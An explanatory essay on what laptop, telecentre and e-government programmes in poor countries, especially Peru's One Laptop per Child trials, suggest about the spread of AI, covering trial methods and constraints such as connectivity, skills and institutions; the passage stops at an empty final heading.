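# What hardware-first technology programmes in poor countries predict about the spread of AI

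## Programmes that start with the equipment, and how their effects are measured

A hardware-first programme supplies devices, access points or digital systems and expects use and benefits to follow without much further support. From the 1990s, governments, aid donors and charities ran many of them in poor countries, meaning those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Some gave laptops to schoolchildren. Others opened shared computer rooms in villages, called telecentres, or moved public records and payments onto computers, known as e-government. Economists later tested a number of these programmes in randomised trials, like those used to test drugs. Their results have become useful again now that artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through the same countries, which have 6.8 billion people according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

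### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced One Laptop per Child at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. He proposed a $100 laptop for the world's poor schoolchildren and estimated that up to 150 million a year could ship by the end of 2007. In November 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, unveiled a working prototype at a summit in Tunis (MIT News, *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society*).

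The engineers designed the laptop, the XO, for the conditions in which children would use it. They sealed it against dirt and moisture, gave it a screen that children could read in bright sun, and left out all motor-driven parts to save power. The plan for supporting the people who would use it was much less detailed. According to *One Laptop Per Child*, an analysis of the programme's early years in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Negroponte's organisation relied on governments to distribute the machines, maintain them, train teachers and even sponsor software in local languages. It expected the laptops to give children the means to teach themselves and each other.

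By mid-2009 each laptop cost $199. Delivery and set-up added 5 to 10 per cent, and teacher training, extra software and repairs were also extra. Governments at first had to order at least a million laptops, but the organisation cut this minimum to 250,000 in April 2007 and later dropped it. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each made early commitments to buy a million, but these purchases never happened. India's education ministry did not take part, mainly because the laptops would have taken money from teachers, buildings and other materials. The factory had made only 370,500 laptops by the third quarter of 2008.

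Orders kept coming, though, mostly from Latin America. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), a ten-year study of the programme in Peru, reports that 40 countries eventually took part and that governments paid about $200 a laptop. Latin America took 82 per cent of the laptops, with 902,000 going to Peru and 585,000 to Uruguay. Governments also bought other makers' laptops for schools, and between 2006 and 2012, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean gave nearly 10 million laptops to public school pupils.

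### Telecentres and e-government

One Laptop per Child aimed to give each pupil a laptop, while a telecentre gives a whole village one place to use a computer. In *Enchanted by Telecentres*, an early paper from Canada's International Development Research Centre, Gomez, Hunt and Lamoureux doubted that any single definition would satisfy everyone. They settled on a physical space that gives the public access to computers and communications for educational, personal, social and economic development. Governments and charities run some telecentres for customers on low incomes, and these often also offer photocopying, book lending or training. Small entrepreneurs run others as for-profit kiosks.

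Much of the promotion of telecentres came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. ITU (2002) called them a promising way to narrow the digital divide, the gap between people with computers and internet access and people without. Its staff expected villagers, especially the young, to learn computing there, and students to reach online libraries and distant instructors. According to ITU's web page *Telecentres*, last updated in June 2009, such centres existed in almost every country. The agency reasoned there that "access to information will lead to empowerment which will eventually lead to development".

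E-government differs in that officials use the equipment. When a ministry puts its payroll, land register or benefit payments on a computer system, the work of clerks changes first, and citizens may notice only that money arrives sooner or in full. One common aim is to cut leakage, the public money that officials record as paid out but that never reaches its intended recipients. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks argued in 2003 that most such projects failed totally or partially, and blamed too large a gap between a project's design and conditions on the ground. Heeks judged projects against their own goals, not by how much a working system benefits citizens. Measuring that benefit requires a comparison with places that did not get the system.

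### From access to outcome

The three kinds of programme share the idea in the ITU's line, that supply brings use and use brings benefit. This idea is easier to test in steps. Access means being able to reach a technology, and use means using it at all. Productive use means using it in a way that raises learning, income or the quality of a service. The outcome is the end result people care about, such as a reading score, a wage or a pension paid in full.

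Peru's XO laptops came with Tetris, a drawing program and about 200 e-books. A child whose laptop sits in a classroom cupboard has access to it, and a child who plays Tetris on it also uses it. That use becomes productive only if the child reads the e-books and reads better as a result, and even then the improvement may be too small to show up in an exam.

A programme can stall at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. For example, about 3.4 billion people are not online by phone, according to the World Bank. Some 300 million of them have no mobile broadband signal where they live (the coverage gap), and the other 3.1 billion live within range of one but stay offline (the usage gap). New masts would therefore help fewer than one in ten of those offline. In sub-Saharan Africa an entry-level internet device costs the poorest fifth of the population about 99 per cent of a month's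 income, according to a 2026 essay on the blog Under Development, so many people in the usage gap can hardly be said to have access even with a signal.

Programmes can also be hardware-first to different degrees. Peru's government planned a one-week, 40-hour course for teachers in its laptop schools and supplied solar panels where there was no electricity. The label still fits because the programme allotted a computer to every child but only a week of training to the teachers who were supposed to build lessons around it.

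### How to read a trial

To find out whether a programme worked, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Comparing people who joined with people who did not is a poor guide, because joining is a choice. IZA World of Labor, a site that summarises labour economics for policymakers, gives the example of job training, where the unemployed workers who enrol may well be those who would have found work anyway.

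In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who receives the programme, so the two groups differ at the outset only by chance, and later differences can be credited to the programme. The lottery is often between schools or villages rather than individuals, because children in one classroom share machines and teachers. Cueto and colleagues followed rural schools in Peru, where a lottery assigned 296 schools to the laptop programme and 235 to a comparison group.

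Suppose researchers use a lottery to offer a device to 100 of 200 families, and only 50 of those 100 use it. A year later, the average score of children in all 100 families offered the device is 2 points higher than that of children in the other 100. Those 2 points are the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone offered a programme, whether or not they took it up. J-PAL, a research network that runs many such trials, describes this as the impact of delivering a programme in the real world, where some people ignore what they are offered.

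The effect on users takes one more step. An average of 2 points over 100 families makes 200 points in total. If the families that left the device in its box gained nothing, all 200 points belong to the 50 users, at 4 points each. In general:

effect per user = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use between the two groups

Here that is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Economists call the result a local average treatment effect, "local" because it applies to people whose use depends on the offer. The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who do not use the device and does not discourage anyone from using one.

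Comparison groups also tend to get the technology. If 10 of the 100 families without an offer bought the device themselves, the difference in use would shrink to 40 percentage points, and the same 2-point gain would imply an effect of 5 points per user. In Peru, the government began sending laptops to some comparison schools in 2011. By 2019 those schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil, so the later years of that trial compare schools with many laptops to schools with fewer.

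EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of political scientists, explains that comparing users directly with non-users is misleading even inside a trial, because the people who turn down an offer are unlikely to be a random selection. In the invented example, the 50 families that use the device might have more schooling, and their children might have scored 6 points above the others without it. Users would then beat non-users by 10 points, although the device raised their scores by 4.

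A finance minister who must pay for every device, including idle ones, needs the 2-point figure, while a designer who wants to know whether the device does any good needs the 4-point one. When the intention-to-treat effect is zero, researchers have to check how much the devices were used before they can explain it, because the effect can be zero either when devices sit idle or when they are used without benefit.

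### What counts as a large effect

Tests have different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD), a unit equal to the typical spread of pupils' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.10 SD moves a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 54th from the bottom. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, gathered 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD among the randomised trials.

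Many researchers used to grade effects by cut-offs that the psychologist Jacob Cohen drew from experiments on American students more than 50 years ago. Matthew Kraft has since used education trials in high-income countries to propose calling effects under 0.05 standard deviations small and those over 0.20 large, according to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Evans and Yuan found larger effects in small studies than in large ones, so a government that expands a promising pilot nationwide should expect smaller effects than the pilot produced.

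Each estimate also has a margin of error, so "no significant effect" can mean either that a trial was too small to detect even a large gain or that it was large enough to rule out all but a small one. The Peruvian trial was big enough to rule out gains in mathematics above 0.05 SD, so any gain it missed would be in Kraft's small category or on its edge. Studies that test many outcomes also risk false positives, because at the usual threshold about one test in twenty will look significant by luck even when the programme does nothing.

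Sometimes researchers cannot assign a technology by lottery, because a government has already given it to everybody or a company has chosen where to lay a cable. They then look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that can stand in for the lottery. Lakdawala and colleagues used the fact that Peruvian schools got internet connections in different years, and compared results before and after each school's connection. María Lucía Yanguas studied Uruguay's laptop programme by comparing age groups with different exposure to it. These comparisons are unreliable if something else changed at the same time, or if the schools connected early were already improving. However, Evans and Yuan found effects of similar size in randomised trials and in studies without a lottery, which is some evidence that the weaker method does not routinely inflate results.

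Even a well-run trial can be a poor guide to what would happen in another country. Many of the best-known trials took place in middle-income countries such as Peru, India and China. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) lists studies of school technology from Chile, India, Kenya, Peru and Romania, none of which the World Bank now classes as low-income. Peru's rural schools were poor by national standards, but nationwide more than nine in ten children finished primary school, and the government made sure that the laptop schools had power. In low-income countries, less than half of the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access. A device that achieved little in Peru could do worse there for lack of electricity, or better if the teaching it replaced were bad enough, and the middle-income trials cannot show which.

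### Why AI enters the comparison

AI has reached poor countries faster than any of the equipment above. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of the traffic to the chatbot ChatGPT within six months of its launch. People who already own a connected phone can get access to AI without new equipment, so the open question is what happens after they have access. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that "the central challenge is often not availability but effective use".

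The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a laptop needs a teacher beside it, while an AI tutor might do part of the teacher's work. Cueto and colleagues also suggest that AI could support more personalised instruction. If so, AI would provide some of the help that earlier devices lacked. Economists use the term "complement" for something a technology needs alongside it to be useful, such as literacy, a trained teacher, electricity or an honest payment office. The binding constraint is the missing complement that currently limits results so much that improving anything else has little effect.

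The likely constraints on the spread of AI are not much disputed. In its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank lists power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality, and says poor countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century if governments close those gaps quickly. Governments need to know which of these is the main constraint. One that pays for masts when the trouble is literacy, or for training when clinics have no drugs, will repeat the laptop programmes' mistake. Electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet some 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still do not have it. The essay on Under Development gives this as a counterexample to the view of some optimists that the gaps will close by themselves because a technology as useful as AI will attract investment in whatever it needs.

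## Three explanations of what holds a technology back

Suppose a health ministry gives a village nurse a tablet with an app for diagnosing children's illnesses, and a year later the village's children are no healthier. People who study such failures usually offer one of three explanations. The connectivity explanation is that the clinic has no signal, or no power to charge the tablet, so the nurse rarely uses the app. The skills explanation is that the tablet works but the nurse cannot follow the app's English or recognise a bad suggestion. The institutions explanation is that incentives are weak because the ministry pays the nurse months late, the drug cupboard is empty, and nobody checks whether the clinic opens.

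Each of these explanations is true in some places. In Mali, according to the World Bank, a more reliable mobile app more than doubled the chance that community health workers completed their minimum number of home visits. Those workers evidently had the skill and the will to make the visits, and poor software had been holding them back. Elsewhere the obstacle is poor reading, since 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot understand a simple text. Officials who take a cut of welfare payments, meanwhile, have little reason to want a computer system that records every transfer.

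Comparisons between countries cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Research by Yan Liu and He Wang, cited by the World Bank, found that people use AI chatbots more intensively in countries with better infrastructure, more schooling and stronger institutions, even after allowing for income per person. Countries that do well on one of these usually do well on the others, so the pattern fits all three explanations. An experiment can do better because it changes one factor and leaves the others alone. The explanations predict different results for four kinds of experiment.

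| Experiment | If connectivity and devices are the constraint | If skills are the constraint | If institutions and incentives are the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give devices alone | Use and results both rise | People use the devices, but results barely change | Devices sit in cupboards or go missing, and results barely change |
| Give internet alone | Results rise among people who already own a device | Use rises, but educated people get most of the benefit | Private use grows, while schools and clinics stay as they were |
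| Add teaching or support | Little gain beyond what the equipment gave | Large gain | Gain while outsiders run the programme, fading when ordinary staff take over |
| Change who controls money and information | No change | Little change | Large gain, even with simple equipment |

In one example of the last experiment, a government starts paying pensions directly to pensioners, so the village official never handles the cash. Nobody learns a new skill, and the equipment can be very basic. If pensioners then receive more money, the constraint was the official's control over it. Giving out devices is a poor way to tell a lack of skills from bad incentives, because results barely change in either case. Even records of use may not settle the question, because a teacher may leave laptops in a cupboard for lack of either training or a reason to use them.

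### Weakest factor or product

Most real places are short of all three things at once, so it also matters how the shortages combine. Take an invented district and score each factor from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully adequate). Connectivity scores 0.2, skills 0.3 and institutions 0.4. There are two simple ways to turn these scores into a result:

weakest factor: result = the lowest of the three scores

product: result = connectivity × skills × institutions

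The weakest-factor form gives a starting level of 0.2 and the product form gives 0.024. The useful comparison is how each responds to improvements, because the starting levels mean little by themselves.

| Change | Weakest factor | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Connectivity raised to 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Skills raised to 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Institutions raised to 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Connectivity and skills both raised to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

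Suppose connectivity scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and skills, the next weakest factor, score 0.3. If the weakest factor sets the result, perfect connectivity raises it only from 0.2 to 0.3, because skills then become the limit. Improving skills or institutions has no effect until connectivity improves, which is what "binding constraint" means in the strict sense. If the factors multiply, perfect connectivity raises the result fivefold, and improving any other factor also helps.

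Suppose a hardware programme raises connectivity from 0.5 to 1 in a district like those with Peru's laptop schools, where the government had already taken care of the power supply. Under the weakest-factor form, the result stays at 0.3 because skills are still the limit. Under the product form, it doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. A trial that finds no effect of hardware therefore favours the weakest-factor form, because in the product form better hardware always helps unless another factor is zero.

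The inference is only as reliable as the trial, though. If skills in that district scored 0.02, the product form would still predict a doubling, but only from 0.004 to 0.008, which no trial could detect. Hardware can also help and harm at the same time, as when children learn from a laptop but also play games on it when they would have been doing homework. A null result only shows that hardware was not the binding constraint in that place, not whether skills or institutions were.

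A minister who accepts the product form can sensibly spend a little on everything, while one who accepts the weakest-factor form has to first find the factor holding the technology back, and expect another to hold it back soon after that one is fixed.

### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for a version of the product form in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011). He said that technology multiplies what people and institutions are already able and willing to do, and that it cannot replace ability or will where either is missing.

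Toyama's idea draws on older research. Philip Agre wrote that in politics "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". Mark Warschauer found that computers could improve schools that were well run and had strong teachers, but had no effect or a negative one in schools that struggled with the basics. Toyama's version can explain the negative effects because it includes people's intentions, which can be bad. For example, a database may help a corrupt office carry out its corruption more efficiently.

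Toyama gave three reasons why technology tends to help the better-off more. The first is that they can afford more of it and companies design it for them. The second is that they have more capacity to use it. Toyama asked readers to imagine a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village, each given an identical internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of better education, contacts and confidence. The third reason is motivation. When a village gets a computer, the main users are young men who play games and watch films. Toyama did not blame them, since few office workers spend their evenings on self-improvement either, and a farmer whose harvest depends more on pests and weather than on effort has learned not to expect much from trying.

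Equal access can therefore increase inequality even though nobody is worse off. Suppose a second district in the invented example also has connectivity of 0.2 but scores 0.9 for skills and 0.8 for institutions. Its result under the product form is 0.144, against 0.024 in the first district. If both get perfect connectivity, their results rise fivefold, to 0.72 and 0.12, and the gap between them grows from 0.12 to 0.60. The gap also widens here under the weakest-factor form, because the second district rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the first only from 0.2 to 0.3.

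Toyama advised attaching technology to organisations that already do good work, and distrusting the "myth of scale". Buying 100,000 computers is much easier than giving 100,000 children a real education, so the computers are tempting whether or not they help. But Toyama's paper is a synthesis of other people's research and includes no new tests. Toyama described the research on telecentres, the paper's main example, as limited in rigour and scale.

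The mobile phone is the most awkward case for the thesis. Toyama accepted that careful research had shown phones removing some of the information gaps in poor countries' markets, and explained this by noting that nearly everybody can talk and wants to. That explanation is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because it implies that capacity depends on what a technology requires of its users and is not a fixed quantity that poor people lack. A technology that requires only speech can help people who have had no schooling or training. Toyama also cited evidence that cable television had empowered rural women in India, although commercial television is mostly entertainment.

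Toyama's answer was that phones amplify harmful and trivial behaviour too. In Uganda, for example, some households put airtime ahead of food and clean water. This shows that phones can do harm, but not that the poor gain less from them than the rich. The thesis also risks circularity, because a researcher who looks for a capable person to explain a project's success will usually find one. To test the thesis properly, researchers have to measure capacity before the technology arrives and then see who gains.

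### Arriving early and being used a lot

Economic historians have studied the same question across two centuries of history. Diego Comin, who worked on the spread of technologies with Bart Hobijn and later with Martí Mestieri, separates two things that the word "diffusion" covers. The adoption lag is the time a technology takes to reach a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses it after that, measured for example by the number of telephones per person.

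Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the adoption lags of poor countries have converged with those of rich ones, while their intensity of use has fallen further behind. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the gap grew because poor countries used the technologies less once they had them. In a 2013 working paper of the same title, they calculated that these changes in diffusion account for 80 per cent of the divergence in incomes since 1820.

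That figure comes from a model of adoption and growth, and it does not establish which way the causation runs, since countries may also use technologies less because they are poor. Low intensity of use is consistent with all three explanations. A country might have few telephones per person because lines are expensive, because few businesses know how to profit from them, or because a state monopoly has no reason to connect more people. The finding does rule out the assumption that the hard part is getting a technology into a country.

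The World Bank drew on this research for its evidence that adoption lags shrank from steam to electricity to the internet. It also compares the internet with ChatGPT. The internet reached 3 per cent of the population in developing countries six years after it did so in high-income ones, and for ChatGPT the lag was five months. The ChatGPT figure counts devices or internet addresses, so one person can be counted twice. It also measures only when the technology arrived, at a low threshold. The World Bank reports that large gaps in intensity of use remain, and Comin and Mestieri found that intensity of use mattered most in the twentieth century.

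### The leapfrogging claim

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that richer countries went through. A country can skip an older technology, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without ever having had many landlines. It can also skip an institution, as when mobile money lets people store and send money without a bank branch. Skipping an institution is harder because a new technology only has to do the old one's job, while an institution usually does several jobs, including some that nobody notices until they are missing.

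AI lets countries skip few technologies, since it needs electricity, some kind of network or device, and usually a data centre somewhere. The World Bank's promise of a century's progress in a decade is therefore a claim about institutions, which take a long time to build because people take a long time to train. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7, and training a doctor takes almost ten years. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in high-income countries. If AI can do some of the work of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, a country could get some of the benefits of a large professional class before it has one.

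The World Bank adds the condition that the complements must be present, and it divides them into two groups. Deployment complements are what any AI tool needs to run and be useful, such as electricity, connectivity, able workers and decent regulation. Customisation complements, mainly local data and technical staff, fit a tool to the place. Both kinds can be mundane. In Thai clinics, a Google Health AI tool that screened people with diabetes for eye disease rejected more than 20 per cent of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that used in training. The tool was meant to speed up screening but created a bottleneck.

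The World Bank's 2016 report on digital technologies already named workers' skills, accountable institutions and rules that let firms compete as the "analog complements" those technologies need. The 2026 report repeats its finding that many developing countries missed the full benefits because they lacked these complements. The Bank now adds reliable electricity and internet access to these foundations, which it says "arguably matter even more" than computing power and data. To get around some of the shortages, it also proposes "small AI", meaning tools designed for the complements a place already has, such as a model that runs offline on a phone or a larger one that people reach by text message or voice call.

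The World Bank's growth projections do not support the claim that AI could deliver a century's progress in a decade, if progress means income. At best, the claim is about access to expertise. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly than without AI. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies, so faster adoption in developing countries would narrow it.

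The World Bank also asked firms and governments what was stopping them from using AI. In India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, firms not using AI most often blamed a lack of knowledge or the cost. Governments named skills and connectivity as the main obstacles in front-line services, and data in back offices. These answers tend to support the skills explanation, but the surveys were poorly suited to detecting the other two. The firms were all formal businesses with at least five workers, whereas more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. None of the seven front-line obstacles the Bank reports concerns officials' pay, absence or honesty, which officials would be unlikely to mention anyway.

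### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

The hope that AI can supply one of its own complements, such as part of a teacher's work, rests on how the software is made. Earlier software followed rules written by programmers. A farm adviser who looks at a blurry photograph of a diseased leaf uses experience that is very hard to write down as rules, so people kept doing that job. AI models learn from examples instead, and they answer in ordinary language. In 2023 researchers gave maize farmers in Kenya a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about planting, soil and pests, a job government advisers had previously done on occasional visits. A farmer who cannot read, or who has only a basic phone, could get similar advice through a voice call.

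This reverses Toyama's prediction about who gains. The World Bank uses the idea of "weak links" from development economics, which implies that a technology brings the largest gains where the thing it supplies is scarcest. A country with few doctors should then gain more from medical AI than one with many. In the invented district, once connectivity is perfect, skills hold the weakest-factor result at 0.3. AI that raised the skills score to 1 would lift that result to 0.4, and would lift the product-form result from 0.12 to 0.4. So if laptops failed because there were too few skilled teachers, their failure is a reason to expect gains from AI.

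But the same arithmetic shows the limits of AI advice. With connectivity still at 0.2, perfect advice would leave the weakest-factor result unchanged. If connectivity were perfect too, the result would rise only to 0.4, the score for institutions. A nurse can use an AI model to find out which drug a child needs, but the clinic must still have the drug in stock and the nurse must still be paid on time. People also have to trust the advice. Governments in the Bank's survey listed distrust of AI and a preference for dealing with people among the obstacles to using AI in public services.

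Judgement is a harder case because it is a skill. AI reduces the skill needed to produce advice, but someone still has to notice when the advice is wrong. The World Bank points out that a tractor built for the wrong kind of farm looks out of place, whereas a model trained on the wrong population still gives answers that sound expert. A doctor might spot the error, but an untrained health worker, who needs the help more, might not. Better models will make fewer such errors, and if they become more reliable than the available staff, the argument from judgement will be much weaker. The arguments from trust and incentives do not depend on how good the model is.

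Researchers can test the disagreement by looking at who gains from AI. The least skilled users should improve most if AI supplies missing skills, and the most skilled should if it amplifies existing ones. The World Bank cites studies of customer support, professional writing and software development in which AI helped less experienced workers catch up. But workers in these jobs can already read well and use a computer, and they have a reason to do the task properly. When researchers in Kenya gave small business owners an AI assistant, only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited.

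## Randomised trials of laptops given to children

From 2009, Peru's education ministry and a group of economists ran experiments that test the connectivity-and-devices explanation. They gave laptops to some children by lottery and changed little else, first in poor rural schools and then in family homes in Lima, the capital.

### Rural schools after 15 months

Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 small rural primary schools in some of Peru's poorest districts. A lottery gave about two-thirds of them XO laptops, most of which arrived around August 2009. After 15 months of the programme, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the other schools.

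Computer use also rose. In the longer working paper of the same title, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) reported that 82 per cent of pupils in laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26 per cent in comparison schools. At home the figures were 42 and 4 per cent. Most children with laptops could run a word processor and look up information on them.

Their scores in mathematics and language did not change. The estimated effect on the average of the two was 0.003 SD. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, was 0.055, so the data cannot rule out effects between about −0.11 and +0.11 SD (about two standard errors on either side). That range just includes a gain of 0.10 SD, the median that Evans and Yuan found for randomised trials in education.

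The researchers examined several ways in which the laptops might have helped and found little sign of any. Pupils did not attend more often or spend longer on homework. They did not read more, although each laptop held about 200 books and only 26 per cent of comparison pupils had more than five books at home. According to records stored on the laptops, pupils used them a good deal for word processing, calculating, games, music and recording. Villarán, whose research on the programme was qualitative, found at best modest changes in how teachers taught. Cristia and colleagues suggested that this was because the laptops had no software directly linked to mathematics or language, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activities suited which parts of the curriculum.

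Many of the laptops also never left the school. National policy allowed children to take them home, but the government would not replace broken or stolen machines, so some head teachers kept them at school. Some parents preferred this because they believed they would have to pay for any damage. Only about 40 per cent of pupils took a laptop home in the week before the survey.

The one hopeful result came from three tests of general mental ability: Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which children chose the figure that completes a pattern; a test of how many words they could list from one starting letter; and a test of matching symbols to numbers at speed. Pupils in laptop schools were ahead by 0.09 to 0.13 SD, which Cristia and colleagues equated to about five months of normal progress. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the laptops had no effect,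 and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive in the published version of their paper.

### The same programme ten years later

Schools may need more than 15 months to learn how to use a new tool, which could explain the null result. Cueto and colleagues tested this in 531 other schools from the same lottery. They could not keep following the original schools because the government had promised laptops to the comparison group once the first study ended in 2011.

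The researchers first tested whether schools got better at using the laptops, by comparing second-grade pupils' national exam results for each year from 2009 to 2016. These pupils had had laptops for about two years at most, so larger gains in later year groups would most likely have meant that teachers had learned how to use them. There was no such trend. With all years pooled, the estimated effect on mathematics was −0.044 SD with a standard error of 0.049, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.05 SD. For reading it was 0.03 SD. These estimates are much more precise than the first trial's, and they rule out an effect even half the size of the median in Evans and Yuan's collection.

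Falling participation weakens the exam data, as only 39 per cent of schools took part by 2016. But laptop schools and comparison schools dropped out at similar rates, and the results hold when the years of low coverage are excluded.

The researchers then followed individual children through school. Those from laptop schools did no better in the eighth-grade exams and were no more likely to finish secondary school or enrol in university. The programme also had no significant effect on total years of schooling, according to the 2026 summary by Cueto and colleagues.

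The only sign of an effect on schooling was that fewer pupils in laptop schools moved up a grade each year. The average yearly rate was 86.9 per cent in comparison schools and 1 percentage point lower in laptop schools. Pupils in laptop schools were also an estimated 2.1 points less likely to finish primary school on time and 2.2 points less likely to apply to university on time, but both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

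Because the researchers tested so many outcomes, they corrected their results with q-values. A q-value is the share of false positives to expect among results at least as strong as the one in question. In the 2024 working paper, the q-value for finishing primary or secondary school on time was 0.134, above the usual limits of 0.05 and 0.10, so the negative effects on on-time completion were not statistically significant after the correction. The loss in yearly progression was only just significant at the 0.10 limit, as the researchers note in *One Laptop Per Child*. The laptops may have done slight harm, but nearly all children eventually finished primary school, with or without them.

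Cueto and colleagues surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013 to find out why so little had changed. Pupils in laptop schools scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a test of using the XO laptop. They did only slightly better on an ordinary computer, a difference that could be due to chance, and no better on internet skills.

Teachers in laptop schools were meant to receive a 40-hour course, but only about 63 per cent reported any training on the XO, compared with 28 per cent in comparison schools. Fewer than a third said that the training had covered learning activities for pupils. Teachers in laptop schools scored no better than the others on tests of using the XO, an ordinary computer or the internet. They reported only 0.8 hours more computer use in class per week than the 3.7 hours in comparison schools, a difference that could be due to chance.

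In 2009 and 2010, when the comparison schools had almost no XOs, pupils in the laptop schools did not score higher than pupils in the comparison schools. Cueto and colleagues report that all their findings hold for these years. The earlier results matter because by 2013 more than 80 per cent of comparison schools had at least one XO. The trial was then comparing a laptop for every child with a few shared ones, and it would miss most of the benefit of laptops if a few shared ones are enough to provide it.

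More of the extra computer use at school was for entertainment than for academic work. The share of pupils who had used a computer for entertainment in the previous week was 14 percentage points higher in laptop schools. The share who had used one for academic work was 10 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. The extra entertainment use came mainly from children in poorer households, and the delays in finishing primary school were larger for children whose parents or guardians had less education. Toyama's theory that technology amplifies existing advantages predicts this pattern, but the support is weak because the delays may not be real.

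### Laptops and then internet at home in Lima

In the rural programme, the laptops reached pupils through a teacher, who might leave them in a cupboard. The Lima trial avoided this by giving laptops to families. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which took place in 14 low-achieving state primary schools. In June and July 2011 the researchers invited parents to public lotteries in each class for four XO laptops that the children could use at home. The lotteries had 540 winners in grades three to five.

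The researchers gave the winners an illustrated manual and seven weeks of Saturday classes on using the laptop. About half of the children came in a typical week. The classes did not include help with schoolwork.

About a year after giving out the laptops, the researchers offered eight months of free high-speed internet to two of the four winners in each class, and to the next in line if a family did not take it up. They offered it to 354 children in total. These children also got a second manual and eight more sessions, which showed them educational websites from the education ministry, Wikipedia and Khan Academy, a free collection of online lessons. The researchers surveyed all the children in November 2012, about five months after the first connections. The table compares children offered both a laptop and internet with those who won neither.

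| November 2012 | No laptop | Laptop and internet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had internet at home | 44% | 73% | +30 points |
| Used internet at home in the past week | 47% | 73% | +27 points |
| Used internet in an internet café in the past week | 46% | 35% | −10 points |
| Used internet anywhere in the past week | 87% | 92% | +6 points |
| Time on a computer the day before | 20 minutes | 34 minutes | +13 minutes |
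| Mathematics and reading, average | −0.01 SD | −0.04 SD | 0.00 SD |

The differences allow for the child's class and, where possible, answers before the lottery, so they do not always equal the exact gap between the two columns.

The offer of internet increased home access more than it increased internet use. Of the surveyed children whom the researchers had offered internet, 81 per cent got it, but the offer raised the share with internet at home by only 30 percentage points because many families in Lima were already buying their own connections. The share who had used the internet in the past week rose by only 6 points, because most of the children without a home connection were already going online elsewhere, often in internet cafés, and those who got one at home went to the cafés less.

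According to the laptops' own records, children opened their laptops on 40 per cent of days just after winning them, and on 16 per cent by December 2011. Use rose again when children got internet access, then fell as that novelty wore off too. Children with internet access visited entertainment sites on 15 per cent of days, communication sites (mainly Facebook) on almost as many, and learning sites on 6 per cent. The children also reported spending about 8 minutes less a day on homework than those without laptops, though the difference could be due to chance.

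Mathematics and reading scores did not change. The offer of a laptop and internet could have raised the average of the two by at most 0.08 SD, compared with children who had no laptop. A second survey in March 2013, after the summer holidays, found no gain either.

If the laptop itself neither helped nor harmed, a gain of at most 0.08 SD averaged over all the children offered internet implies a gain of at most about 0.27 SD per child newly connected at home, because the offer raised the share with home internet by 30 percentage points. This rules out only very large benefits. The offer raised the share who went online at all by only 6 points, so the same division gives a limit of 1.3 SD per child newly online, which excludes almost nothing. The trial is therefore strong evidence about offering home internet in a city where children can already get online, but very weak evidence about children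 who would otherwise never go online.

One result suggests that stronger pupils gained more. Among children who scored above average before the trial, those with a laptop and internet scored 0.20 SD higher than those with only a laptop. But they scored only 0.06 SD higher than those with neither, a difference that was not significant, and the researchers could not show that strong and weak pupils responded differently.

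### Results from other countries

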